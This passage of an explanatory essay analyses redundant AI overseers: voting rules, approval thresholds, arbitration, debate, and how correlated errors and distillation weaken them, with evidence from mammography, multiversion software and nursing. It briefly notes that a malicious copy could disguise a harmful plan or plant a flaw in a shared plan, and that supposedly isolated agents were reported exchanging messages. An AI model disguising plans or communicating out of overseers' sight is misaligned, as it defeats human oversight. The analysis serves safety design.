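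Verdicts from a flat vote of nine therefore vary widely in reliability. With ε at 1%, a 9 to 0 verdict is almost certainly right, but a 5 to 4 verdict is only as reliable as the answer of a single copy, which is wrong 1% of the time. Waiting for a fixed lead gives every verdict the same reliability. This method is a case of the sequential probability ratio test, and Meyerson and colleagues say they chose it because that test is optimal. But if a vote runs long because copies that supposedly fail 1% of the time split almost evenly, ε is probably much higher on that question.

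The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, as the size of a flat vote does. With ε at 1%, raising k by one allows about 99 times as many questions at the same overall risk. The number of votes on any one question has no upper limit, which is a problem when there is a deadline, but few questions need many votes. With k at four and ε at 1%, about 96% of questions finish after four votes, and more than 99.8% after six. The first four copies can work at the same time, because every question needs at least four votes.

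### Requiring more than a majority

A majority vote treats both kinds of mistake alike, but approving a dangerous plan may be much worse than refusing a safe one. The number of approvals required is then worth changing. If each of three copies misjudges a plan 1% of the time, whether the plan is safe or dangerous, the options are:

| Approvals required out of three | Chance of approving a dangerous plan | Chance of refusing a safe plan |
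|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

If all three copies must approve, a dangerous plan gets through only when they all fail, with probability ε³, or one in a million. But any one of them can block a safe plan, so the rate of wrongful refusals rises to 1 − (1 − ε)³, or about 3%.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is and how common dangerous plans are. Unanimity and majority voting treat a plan differently only when two copies approve it and one objects. With ε at 1%, such a split is 99 times as likely for a safe plan as for a dangerous one. If half of all plans are dangerous, unanimity is better when a wrongful approval is more than 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If one plan in a thousand is dangerous, the threshold rises to about 99,000 times. Unanimity would be far too strict for checking the wording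 of an email, but quite reasonable for giving an agent access to a power grid, especially if a person can easily review refused plans.

Automatic resubmission would undermine the protection. If a dangerous plan goes to three fresh copies every time it fails, a thousand attempts raise its chance of approval from one in a million to about one in a thousand. A group that can take an occasional extra vote can do better than unanimity. Suppose it approves a plan when approvals lead by three and refuses when refusals lead by two. By the gambler's ruin formula for unequal stakes, the chance of approving a dangerous plan stays almost the same, at about one in a million, but the chance of refusing a safe one falls from 3% to 0.01%. A safe plan needs 3.06 votes on average, barely more than the three needed for unanimity. Unanimity makes most sense when there is no time for extra votes.

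These calculations assume that the copies vote separately and that a split vote counts as a refusal. In real juries, members who disagree keep talking and may change their minds. Grofman and colleagues report studies based on observed jury behaviour in which juries using majority rule made fewer mistakes of both kinds than juries that had to be unanimous. This result depends on the assumption that a correct minority is no more persuasive than an equally large incorrect one. If overseers must argue until they all agree, a unanimous verdict may show only that the last dissenter gave in.

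In larger groups, requiring a proportion of the votes can also block safe plans. Suppose each copy approves a safe plan 80% of the time and approval requires five sixths of the votes. A safe plan then passes about 56% of the time with 12 copies, but only about a fifth of the time with 120. List shows that the chance of approval tends to zero as the group grows whenever individual accuracy is below the required proportion, so adding copies eventually blocks nearly every safe plan. Requiring a margin of votes instead avoids this, because the chances of approving a safe plan and of refusing a dangerous one both tend to 1 as the group grows.

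## Noticing disagreement and settling on one answer

A vote shows that some copy has failed when the answers differ, and it also chooses which answer to use. Detecting a failure takes fewer copies than choosing an answer. If two copies give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but no one can tell which from the answers alone. A third copy can break the tie.

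Comparing answers from n copies can reveal up to n − 1 failures, since a single working copy will disagree with the wrong answers. Voting reliably picks the right answer only when fewer than n/2 copies fail, although a minority of right answers can still win if the wrong ones differ. With five copies, for example, two matching right answers beat three different wrong ones.

The figures below are for a yes-or-no question, with independent errors and ε at 1%:

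| Copies | Failures they can reveal | Failures they can outvote | Chance that the answers differ | Chance that all agree on the wrong answer | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.98% | 1 in 10,000 | no majority if they differ |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.97% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.90% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

Two copies plus a person who reliably settles their disagreements fail about a third as often as three copies that vote. The person has to look at only one question in 50. If nobody is available and the system has to act anyway, the copies must settle disagreements as well as detect them.

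### Asking a third copy only when two disagree

If the first two of three copies agree on a yes-or-no question, the third can't change the result. So it makes sense to ask two copies first and a third only if they differ. With ε at 1%, they differ with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%, and the average cost is about 2.02 consultations per question instead of three. The failure rate is

P(wrong) = ε² + 2ε(1 − ε) × ε = 3ε² − 2ε³

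which is exactly the failure rate of a majority of three. The ε² is the chance that the first two copies are both wrong, about 0.01%. The rest is the chance that they differ and the third copy sides with the wrong one, about 0.02%.

Two thirds of the remaining failures come from the 2% of questions that reach the third copy, so extra effort is best spent there. Consulting more copies until one answer leads by two votes, as in the gambler's-ruin rule, raises the average number of consultations to only 2.04 and lowers the failure rate to about 0.01%. A flawless arbiter would do hardly any better, because it would never see the questions that the first two copies both get wrong.

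### Two readers and an arbiter

Breast-screening programmes have used a human version of this scheme for years. Two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides, a step called arbitration.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them. Recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%. The programme found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had flagged. Double reading with arbitration found more cancers than single reading and recalled fewer women. The extra cancers tended to be smaller and of lower grade, so detecting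 them probably benefits patients less than detecting the others.

Without arbitration, a second reader catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* gives figures for 99,013 Dutch women under a rule that recalled anyone flagged by either reader. The second reader increased the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, or between six and seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

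An arbiter can also dismiss a correct warning. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes a woman whom the first reader flagged but the consensus reading cleared. Her cancer was found before her next screening. Most disputed warnings are false, though. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, counted 5,635 arbitrations at one English unit. The third reader called 27% of the women for assessment, and 128 of them had cancer.

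The average number of readings is close to the theoretical figure. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, the two readers agreed for 94.4% of 28,636 women. If each disagreement takes one more reading, the average is about 2.06 readings per woman.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of readings with AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the group with standard double reading, a reduction of 44.2%. The AI group had about 1.16 readings per woman, compared with 2.07 in the other group.

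The trial's final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They cover nearly 106,000 women and include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
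| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be chance, but the MASAI trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its main aim. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI and could see the AI's risk score, so the AI didn't replace a reader outright. The ScreenTrustCAD trial replaced one of two radiologists with AI. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, that pairing found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0% to 9%.

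The MASAI trial suggests that second opinions can be allocated by risk as well as by disagreement. But radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the riskier images, so the trial can't separate the effect of better allocation from the effect of better-informed radiologists.

### When many answers are acceptable

A mammogram reader chooses between two answers, but an overseer may have to write a plan or an explanation. When many answers are possible, independent mistakes rarely match, so agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right. Suppose each copy is wrong 20% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two copies that agree are both wrong about one time in 17. If a question has one right answer and mistakes are spread evenly over 100 wrong ones, two copies that agree are both wrong only about one time in 1,600.

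Asking a third copy after a disagreement gives the right answer 89.6% of the time in both cases. On the yes-or-no question, the other 10.4% of results are wrong. With 100 possible wrong answers, only 0.12% are wrong, and in the remaining 10.3% the three copies give three different answers. Nearly all the errors have become visible failures, which a person can look into. (Copies that rely on the same faulty handbook will still agree on the same mistake.)

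Good answers can also differ from one another, so disagreement alone doesn't identify a bad one. Christiano gives an example with 99 good answers and one bad one, in which each copy picks one of the 100 at random. If copies with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, swapping the bad answer with a good one would leave any pattern of votes just as likely. No rule for counting votes can then single out the bad answer, and the group fails 1% of the time, the same as a single copy, however many copies vote.

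Choosing the most common answer can be less reliable than asking a single copy. Suppose the good copies spread their answers evenly over 990 good plans, while the 1% of bad copies all propose the same bad plan. Among 10,000 copies, the bad plan gets about 100 votes and each good plan gets about ten. The bad plan nearly always wins, although 99% of the copies proposed a good one.

Exact matching therefore suits questions with one right answer in a standard form, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. A program still has to find that answer in the text. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), a study of debate among language models, takes the last answer in a model's response, because models often quote one another before concluding and the first answer may be another model's. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) uses a separate prompt to have the model extract its final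 solution from its previous response. This adds another consultation, which can also fail.

Another option is to group answers by meaning. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, suggest counting two answers as agreeing when some measure of their similarity passes a threshold. One such measure is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. That measure would be dangerous for prescriptions, because "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are one edit apart. A language model could compare the meanings instead, but it will sometimes be wrong too.

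The judge does much more harm by accepting a wrong answer as equivalent to a right one than by treating two equivalent right answers as different. In the scheme that asks a third copy only on disagreement, with ε at 1%, making the first mistake 5% of the time raises the group's failure rate from 0.03% to about 0.08%, because the group stops early and uses the wrong answer in half of these cases. Making the second mistake 5% of the time mostly just leads the group to ask a third copy unnecessarily, which adds about 0.05 consultations per question on average. The judge should therefore be strict and treat doubtful pairs as different. A malicious copy could word a harmful plan to look like a harmless one, so the judge may wrongly accept its answers more than 5% of the time.

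A judge can also examine the points where answers diverge. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, split each agent's reasoning into steps and merged sufficiently similar steps to form a tree that branches wherever the agents diverge. A judge model then compared the next few steps on each branch and chose the better-supported one. To stop the judge from simply favouring the popular branch, they trained it on cases where popularity was an unreliable guide to the right answer.

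In tests with small models, this method was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On a set of school mathematics problems, it recovered the right answer in 65% of the cases where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. A judge model without this step-by-step comparison averaged slightly below majority voting in three of the four systems tested, so a judge seems to do better when it has a small, specific disagreement to settle.

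Approval voting, which Christiano chose, avoids the question of whether answers are equivalent, because three different good plans can each receive three approvals. In *Voting or Consensus?*, each agent votes for one solution by number, so three agents that each prefer their own plan would tie. Approval voting still requires good copies to recognise one another's plans as good, which they can't do in the example with 99 good answers.

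### Plans that only one copy knows

Recognising a good action is harder when the action is part of a longer plan. Suppose three copies write a detective novel together and vote on each chapter. All three propose good openings, and in the winning one, the butler hides a letter. Only the copy that wrote this opening has a plan for what the letter says and how it will expose the murderer. If that copy fails in chapter nine, the other two can't finish its plot and may not notice that the chapter is wrong.

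Christiano argues that in any sequence of decisions, choosing one agent's action commits the group to a plan that only that agent holds. Voting again at every step gives little protection, because the other agents don't know what the plan requires. In the worst case, the group is only as reliable as the agent it follows, and its failure rate rises from 0.03% back to 1%.

His solution requires the agents to do more than recognise good actions. For any private state that one agent could produce, such as a plan or an idea of where the work is going, the agents must be able to develop a consensus private state that serves the same purpose. If one agent fails, the others can continue from that state. He would also accept a state shared by only two agents, as long as the third could arbitrate if one of the two later failed.

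For language models, the consensus state could be a written plan that every copy reads before each step. The plan would have to include the reasons for each decision, since a copy told that the butler hid a letter, but not why the plot needs it, can't evaluate the next chapter. Writing the plan takes time, and anything a copy can't put into words is lost. A bad copy could also insert a flaw that all the others would then follow, so the group has to check the plan at least as carefully as any single action.

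### Whether copies should talk before voting

Agreeing on a plan requires conversation, and conversation can spread one copy's mistake to the others. Experiments on debate among language models suggest how the benefit compares with the harm. In a typical debate, each model answers alone, then reads the others' answers and answers again, for one or more rounds. A majority vote on the last answers gives the result.

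Choi and colleagues separated the effects of voting and debate. They ran five copies of one model on seven sets of questions and compared a vote on the initial answers with debates of two, three and five rounds. In some debates each copy saw all the other answers, in some it saw only a few, and in others a central agent combined them. With the Qwen2.5-7B model, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and the plain vote 76.9%. With Llama3.1-8B, the same three figures were 62.0%, about 70% and 72.4%.

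Nearly all of voting's lead with Qwen comes from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the form of debate that did best overall scored 76%. On the other six sets, that form of debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting stays ahead even without the arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which agents learn from one another only by counting answers. Suppose each of five agents starts with ten counters, six for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and answers by drawing a counter at random. Each agent then adds one counter for each answer it has seen, including its own. On average, three of the five answers are right, so each agent ends up with nine right counters out of 15, and its chance of being right is still 60%.

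A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. An agent's chance of being right still changes in any particular debate. Five right answers would raise it to 73%, while one right answer out of five would lower it to 47%. Because all five agents' chances change together, their next votes are no longer independent. In this example, a vote on the initial answers is right 68.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% after one round of debate.

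The conclusion depends heavily on assuming that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. Debate would help if agents could recognise a correct argument. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. Choi and colleagues also tested an idealised debate in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it. This easily beat plain voting, but it requires someone to know the right answer. Two practical substitutes, which pull agents towards the majority's answer, raised Qwen's average to between 74% and 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

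Ferreira and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026, with 23 models of up to 109 billion parameters. Three copies debated for three rounds, which produces nine answers, and the control was a majority vote on nine independent answers from the same model:

| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote on nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
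| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference on common-sense questions was statistically significant. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens because the copies had to reread one another's answers in every round. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long debates had silently exceeded the amount of text the models could process. Correcting this moved debate from 1.8 points behind the vote to level with it. Some earlier studies may have underrated debate for the same reason.

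Discussion did correct some mistakes. Changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong, and groups of copies of one model overturned 42.9% of wrong first-round majorities. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers. The counting model doesn't account for these corrections, but asking more copies independently worked at least as well and used less compute.

Another reason to collect overseers' answers independently before they talk is that disagreement warns them something has gone wrong. Discussion can end the disagreement without correcting the mistake, as the unanimous wrong answers in *Who Convinced Whom?* showed. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) also notes that agents in a debate can converge on a wrong answer under social pressure.

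Mammogram readers influence one another even when they don't talk. In the records of 1.1 million women from the English trial, only some second readers could see the first reader's decision. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, second readers recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. Centres that hid the decision recalled slightly fewer women overall and found about as many cancers, although other differences between the centres may explain part of this.

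*ARLArena* (2026) describes a procedure in which each agent first answers alone, and the group accepts any answer that more than half of them give. If no answer has a majority, the agents read one another's reasoning and try again. This avoids most of the discussion on easy questions and stops a persuasive agent with a wrong answer from breaking up a correct majority, but it also accepts a wrong majority answer without discussion.

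The procedure helps less with plans, because three sensible copies will rarely write the same plan, so they will nearly always have to talk. The group could then ask fresh copies, which haven't seen the conversation, to approve or reject the agreed plan. Nothing a bad copy had said in the conversation would influence their votes, but they could all miss a flaw it had hidden in the plan.

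## How shared errors limit what voting can do

The failure rates given so far for voting come from multiplying the copies' failure rates together, which is valid only if the copies fail independently. Copies of one model have the same training and read the same prompt, so they will often make the same mistake. Even a slight tendency to make the same mistakes can undo most of the gain from voting, and the usual way of measuring that tendency gives almost no indication of the loss.

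### Correlation and the effective number of votes

If each copy fails with probability ε, two independent copies both fail with probability ε². The correlation ρ measures how far the real figure is above that:

P(both fail) = ε² + ρ × ε(1 − ε)

When the correlation ρ between the copies' errors is 0, the errors are independent, and when ρ is 1, the copies always fail together. If each copy's error rate ε is 1% and ρ is 0.1, two copies both fail about 0.11% of the time, 11 times as often as independent copies would.

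Now suppose n copies answer each question, and consider the share of them that fails. If the errors are independent, this share has variance ε(1 − ε)/n, so it settles closer to ε as n grows. Correlation adds a contribution of ρε(1 − ε) for every ordered pair of copies, and there are n(n − 1) such pairs. Dividing the total by n² gives

Variance = ε(1 − ε) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

A group of m independent copies would have a variance of ε(1 − ε)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

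m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine votes at ρ = 0.1 are worth 9/1.8, or five. However many copies vote, m never exceeds 1/ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Nine votes are worth | 101 votes are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one household, because their answers tend to be alike. The correction is right for averages. If nine overseers score an answer and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, their average is exactly as precise as the average of five independent scores.

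### Why the effective number can mislead

A majority vote isn't an average. It fails only when most of the copies fail at once, and ρ describes only pairs.

Suppose each of nine copies looks up its figures in a different handbook, except that on one question in ten they all use the same one. Every handbook is wrong 1% of the time, so ε is 1% and ρ is 0.1. The vote fails whenever the copies share a handbook and it is wrong, which happens once in 1,000 questions. But with ρ at 0.1, nine votes should be equivalent to five independent ones, which would fail only about once in 100,000 questions.

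The gap can be much larger when ρ is small. Suppose that one question in 10,000 is misleading and makes each copy fail 90% of the time, while on all other questions each copy fails 1% of the time. Averaged over all questions, a copy fails 1.009% of the time. The correlation is only 0.008, so nine votes are supposedly worth about eight and a half. But on a misleading question the majority is almost certain to be wrong:

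| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority if errors are independent | Chance with one misleading question in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Voting among nine copies fails on about one in 10,000 questions, nearly 8,000 times as often as it would if their errors were independent. It still cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but five copies achieve nearly all of that reduction.

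The same ε and ρ can also come from a fairly harmless situation. If each copy fails 0.12% of the time on half of the questions and 1.9% on the other half, the average failure rate and the correlation match those in the table. But a vote of nine copies fails about once in seven million questions, almost 700 times less often. So ε and ρ alone aren't enough to predict how well a vote will work.

Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. If errors were independent, a 9 to 0 verdict would be wrong less than once in 10¹⁷ cases. With the misleading questions included, it is wrong about once in 24,000, because all nine copies agree on the wrong answer to 39% of those questions. Waiting until one answer is four votes ahead doesn't help either, because the wrong answer quickly gains that lead on the misleading questions.

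A developer would have trouble finding the problem by testing. A test of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of containing no misleading questions, and it takes about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

### Programs by different authors

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write a program from the same specification and voting on the programs' outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results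 with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 126 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Some programmers had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results when numbers are rounded. Others had mishandled points that lie on a straight line.

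By their counts, a majority of three randomly chosen versions would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 698 for an average single version. That is a 19-fold improvement, whereas independent errors would have given one of nearly 480-fold. The average correlation between two versions was only about 0.018, which would make three votes worth 2.9 independent ones. As in the example of the misleading questions, the low average correlation hides how much shared errors weaken the vote.

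The students weren't copying one another, and their programs didn't need a common author to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Two programmers who never communicate both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

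P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, even programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than independence predicts. By the definition of ρ, the correlation between their failures equals the variance of θ divided by ε(1 − ε). Separating the copies prevents them from influencing one another, but it doesn't make hard questions easier, so their errors can still be correlated.

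Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs written by different methods. How often two such programs fail together depends on whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Copies of a single model that read the same prompt can't gain this way, because the same inputs are hard for all of them.

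### People who check each other's work

Engineers who estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear plants have long had to put numbers on dependence between people. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983) describes a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, with five levels of dependence. If N is the chance that a second person would make an error on their own, each level gives the chance that they err once the first person has:

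| Dependence | Chance that the second person errs too | With N at 1% | Chance that both err, if the first also errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6.0% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15.1% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 0.51% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

When both people have the same error rate, the formulas for low, moderate and high dependence are equivalent to correlations of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. Even low dependence makes a double failure six times as likely. Swain and Guttmann chose these constants by judgement, so the table reflects how seriously experienced analysts took the problem and doesn't measure it.

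Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs, so there are some measurements of how much a second checker helps. *Administering non-restricted medications in hospital* (Kruse et al., 1992), an Australian trial, compared wards where one nurse gave out drugs with wards where two did. Errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. The second nurse helped but left about 71% of the errors in place, far more than one would expect from two careful, independent checkers.

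In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two mistakes in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Single checkers noticed a wrong vial 54% of the time, and pairs always did. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, single checkers noticed 9% of the time and pairs 33%. The trial had so few pairs that it showed little about correlation, but detection depended strongly on the kind of mistake. Dosing errors are hard for anyone to spot without redoing the calculation, so even pairs missed most of them.

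In ordinary practice, the two checks in a double check are rarely independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses in a children's hospital. Of 3,563 doses that required a double check, the nurses checked only 36 independently. In nearly all the other cases, one nurse told the other something that could prime them to expect a particular answer, such as the dose the first nurse had worked out. Where double-checking was compulsory, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between these primed checks and fewer errors.

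Redundancy can also change how carefully each person works. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gives three reasons why adding guards might not make nuclear sites safer. An extra guard may be a thief, guards may become less careful because they trust one another to stay alert, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. Sagan argues from organisational theory and past cases, and doesn't estimate how large these effects are.

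Two people who rely on each other can slacken enough to cancel the benefit of having a second person. Suppose one person working alone misses 1% of dangers, but two people who rely on each other each miss 10%. Even if their errors are independent, they will both miss the same 1% of dangers, so the pair does no better than one person working alone. In general, if errors are independent, the benefit disappears once each person's failure rate rises to the square root of what it was.

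Copies of a model don't get bored, and nobody has to tell a copy that eight others are answering the same question. Sagan's argument applies more to the people around the copies. A person who settles disagreements between two copies sees only about one question in 50, and may come to trust the rest without looking. Developers might also give a system more dangerous work because it has nine overseers, relying on a failure rate they calculated by assuming that the overseers err independently.

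### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting on nine answers from the same language model, and their voting results give a rough idea of how dependent the errors of a model's copies are. On school mathematics problems, the vote was right 91.0% of the time, whereas nine independent copies with the accuracy of a single answer would have been right 99.8% of the time. On academic multiple-choice questions, the vote was right 76.8% of the time, and independent copies would have been right about 90% of the time. These estimates for independent copies are somewhat too high because the results average over strong and weak models. Still, most of the errors that remained after voting must have been on questions that a model usually gets wrong.

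Using different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would match 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

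Measuring how often models share errors is difficult because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right on 81% of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance at each pair's accuracy. They still found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Language models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy, so an overseer of this kind is most lenient towards mistakes it would make itself.

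A recent test of legal knowledge shows what shared mistakes do to a vote. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 four-option questions to 15 models without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (If this average includes questions that only one model missed, it is somewhat inflated, because a lone model always agrees with itself.)

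| | Share of the 305 questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

Fifteen independent voters, each with the models' average accuracy, would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time, even if all the wrong votes had gone to the same option. Three such voters would have reached 83.9%, so by this measure the 15 models' vote was about as accurate as a vote of three independent models.

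Majority voting beat the average model by nearly ten percentage points, but Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help. That is true if someone already knows which model is best. They also take the 98.4% figure as a sign that the models collectively know the answers and that voting fails to extract them. This seems too generous, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

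The pattern of successes fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation well. All 15 models were right on 95 questions, where independence predicts about three. All of them were wrong on five questions, where independence predicts practically none. Two of these five had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and the models preferred a concrete option. Another asked about a government resolution that the models had not been given. One of the ten hardest questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Some shared failures therefore come from the questions rather than the models, and a faulty answer key can make good models appear to share a mistake.

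A judge can sometimes recover the right answer if it has at least one vote. Yang and colleagues' method, which compares the reasoning at the point where answers diverge, did so in 82% of such cases on a set of competition mathematics problems. A judge has less to check in a legal question about which authority has jurisdiction, because a model either recalls the rule or doesn't, and its reasoning may contain no step that can be checked.

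The prompt can also be a common cause of errors. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, asked models to choose one of five actions for 50 real product and policy changes, such as shipping the change, delaying it or mitigating its effects. Each action was the correct answer in ten cases. The original prompt didn't define the actions, and three leading models from two companies chose "mitigate" 36, 33 and 35 times. This shared tendency alone would often have made a vote among the three wrong. Adding definitions to the prompt, without changing the models, cut these numbers to 16, 18 and 19 and raised each model's accuracy by between 24 and 34 percentage points. Common causes of this sort are the most encouraging kind because a developer who finds one can remove it with little effort.

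Khedar and colleagues also used a panel of four models as judges, and their results show why agreement within a panel is easy to over-interpret. The judges rated real and simulated public reactions to 16 of the changes without knowing which were which. Two judges' ratings of how favourable a reaction was came within one point of each other in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair. But by the same ratings, the simulated reaction was on the same side as the real one in only 69% to 75% of cases, depending on the judge. Always predicting opposition would have matched about 69% of the time, because 11 of the 16 changes provoked a backlash. The judges' errors may also have had a pattern. The two cloud-run judges rated the simulated reactions slightly milder than the real ones, and the two with openly available weights rated them slightly more negative. With 16 cases this could be chance,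 but a panel of only one type would have agreed that the simulations were biased in one direction.

Sampling settings also affect how much voting helps. Manrique and colleagues turned off the randomness in their models' answers so that others could reproduce the results. That makes sense for a test, but nine copies of one model run this way would nearly always give the same answer, so ρ would be close to 1 and eight of the nine consultations would add almost no information. Developers also need to verify that separate copies stay separate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

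### How distillation spreads a teacher's errors

Christiano's plan makes shared errors more likely because it repeatedly trains one fast model to reproduce a slow group's answers. Every copy in the next round comes from that model and has the same errors it learned.

Suppose a teacher is wrong on 1% of yes-or-no questions, and each of nine students independently gives a different answer from the teacher 2% of the time. Each student is then wrong on about 3% of questions. A majority vote among the nine almost always matches the teacher's answer, so it is wrong on about 1%. Voting removes the errors that students make independently, but adding more students cannot bring the error rate below the teacher's.

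Distillation can also turn a chance failure into a shared one. If the slow group happens to get a training question wrong, it would probably get it right on a second try. But if the fast model learns the wrong answer, every copy will repeat it, and a vote among the copies can't remove the error. Asking the group each training question several times and taking a vote would catch many of these errors before training, but it requires more consultations.

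Khedar and colleagues saw some of this in practice when they trained smaller models on the output of a larger one. Over successive rounds of training, the smaller models went from agreeing with one of ten past verdicts by the teacher to agreeing with seven, but their accuracy on the 50 real cases barely moved. Ten verdicts is a very small sample, but the result is a warning, because a developer who tracked only agreement would have seen steady progress. They also argue formally that if the model producing the answers and the models judging them all learn from the same teacher, the whole group inherits that teacher's error rate. They therefore took their critic from a different model family and didn't train it on the teacher's output.

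### Yudkowsky's objection to trained imitators

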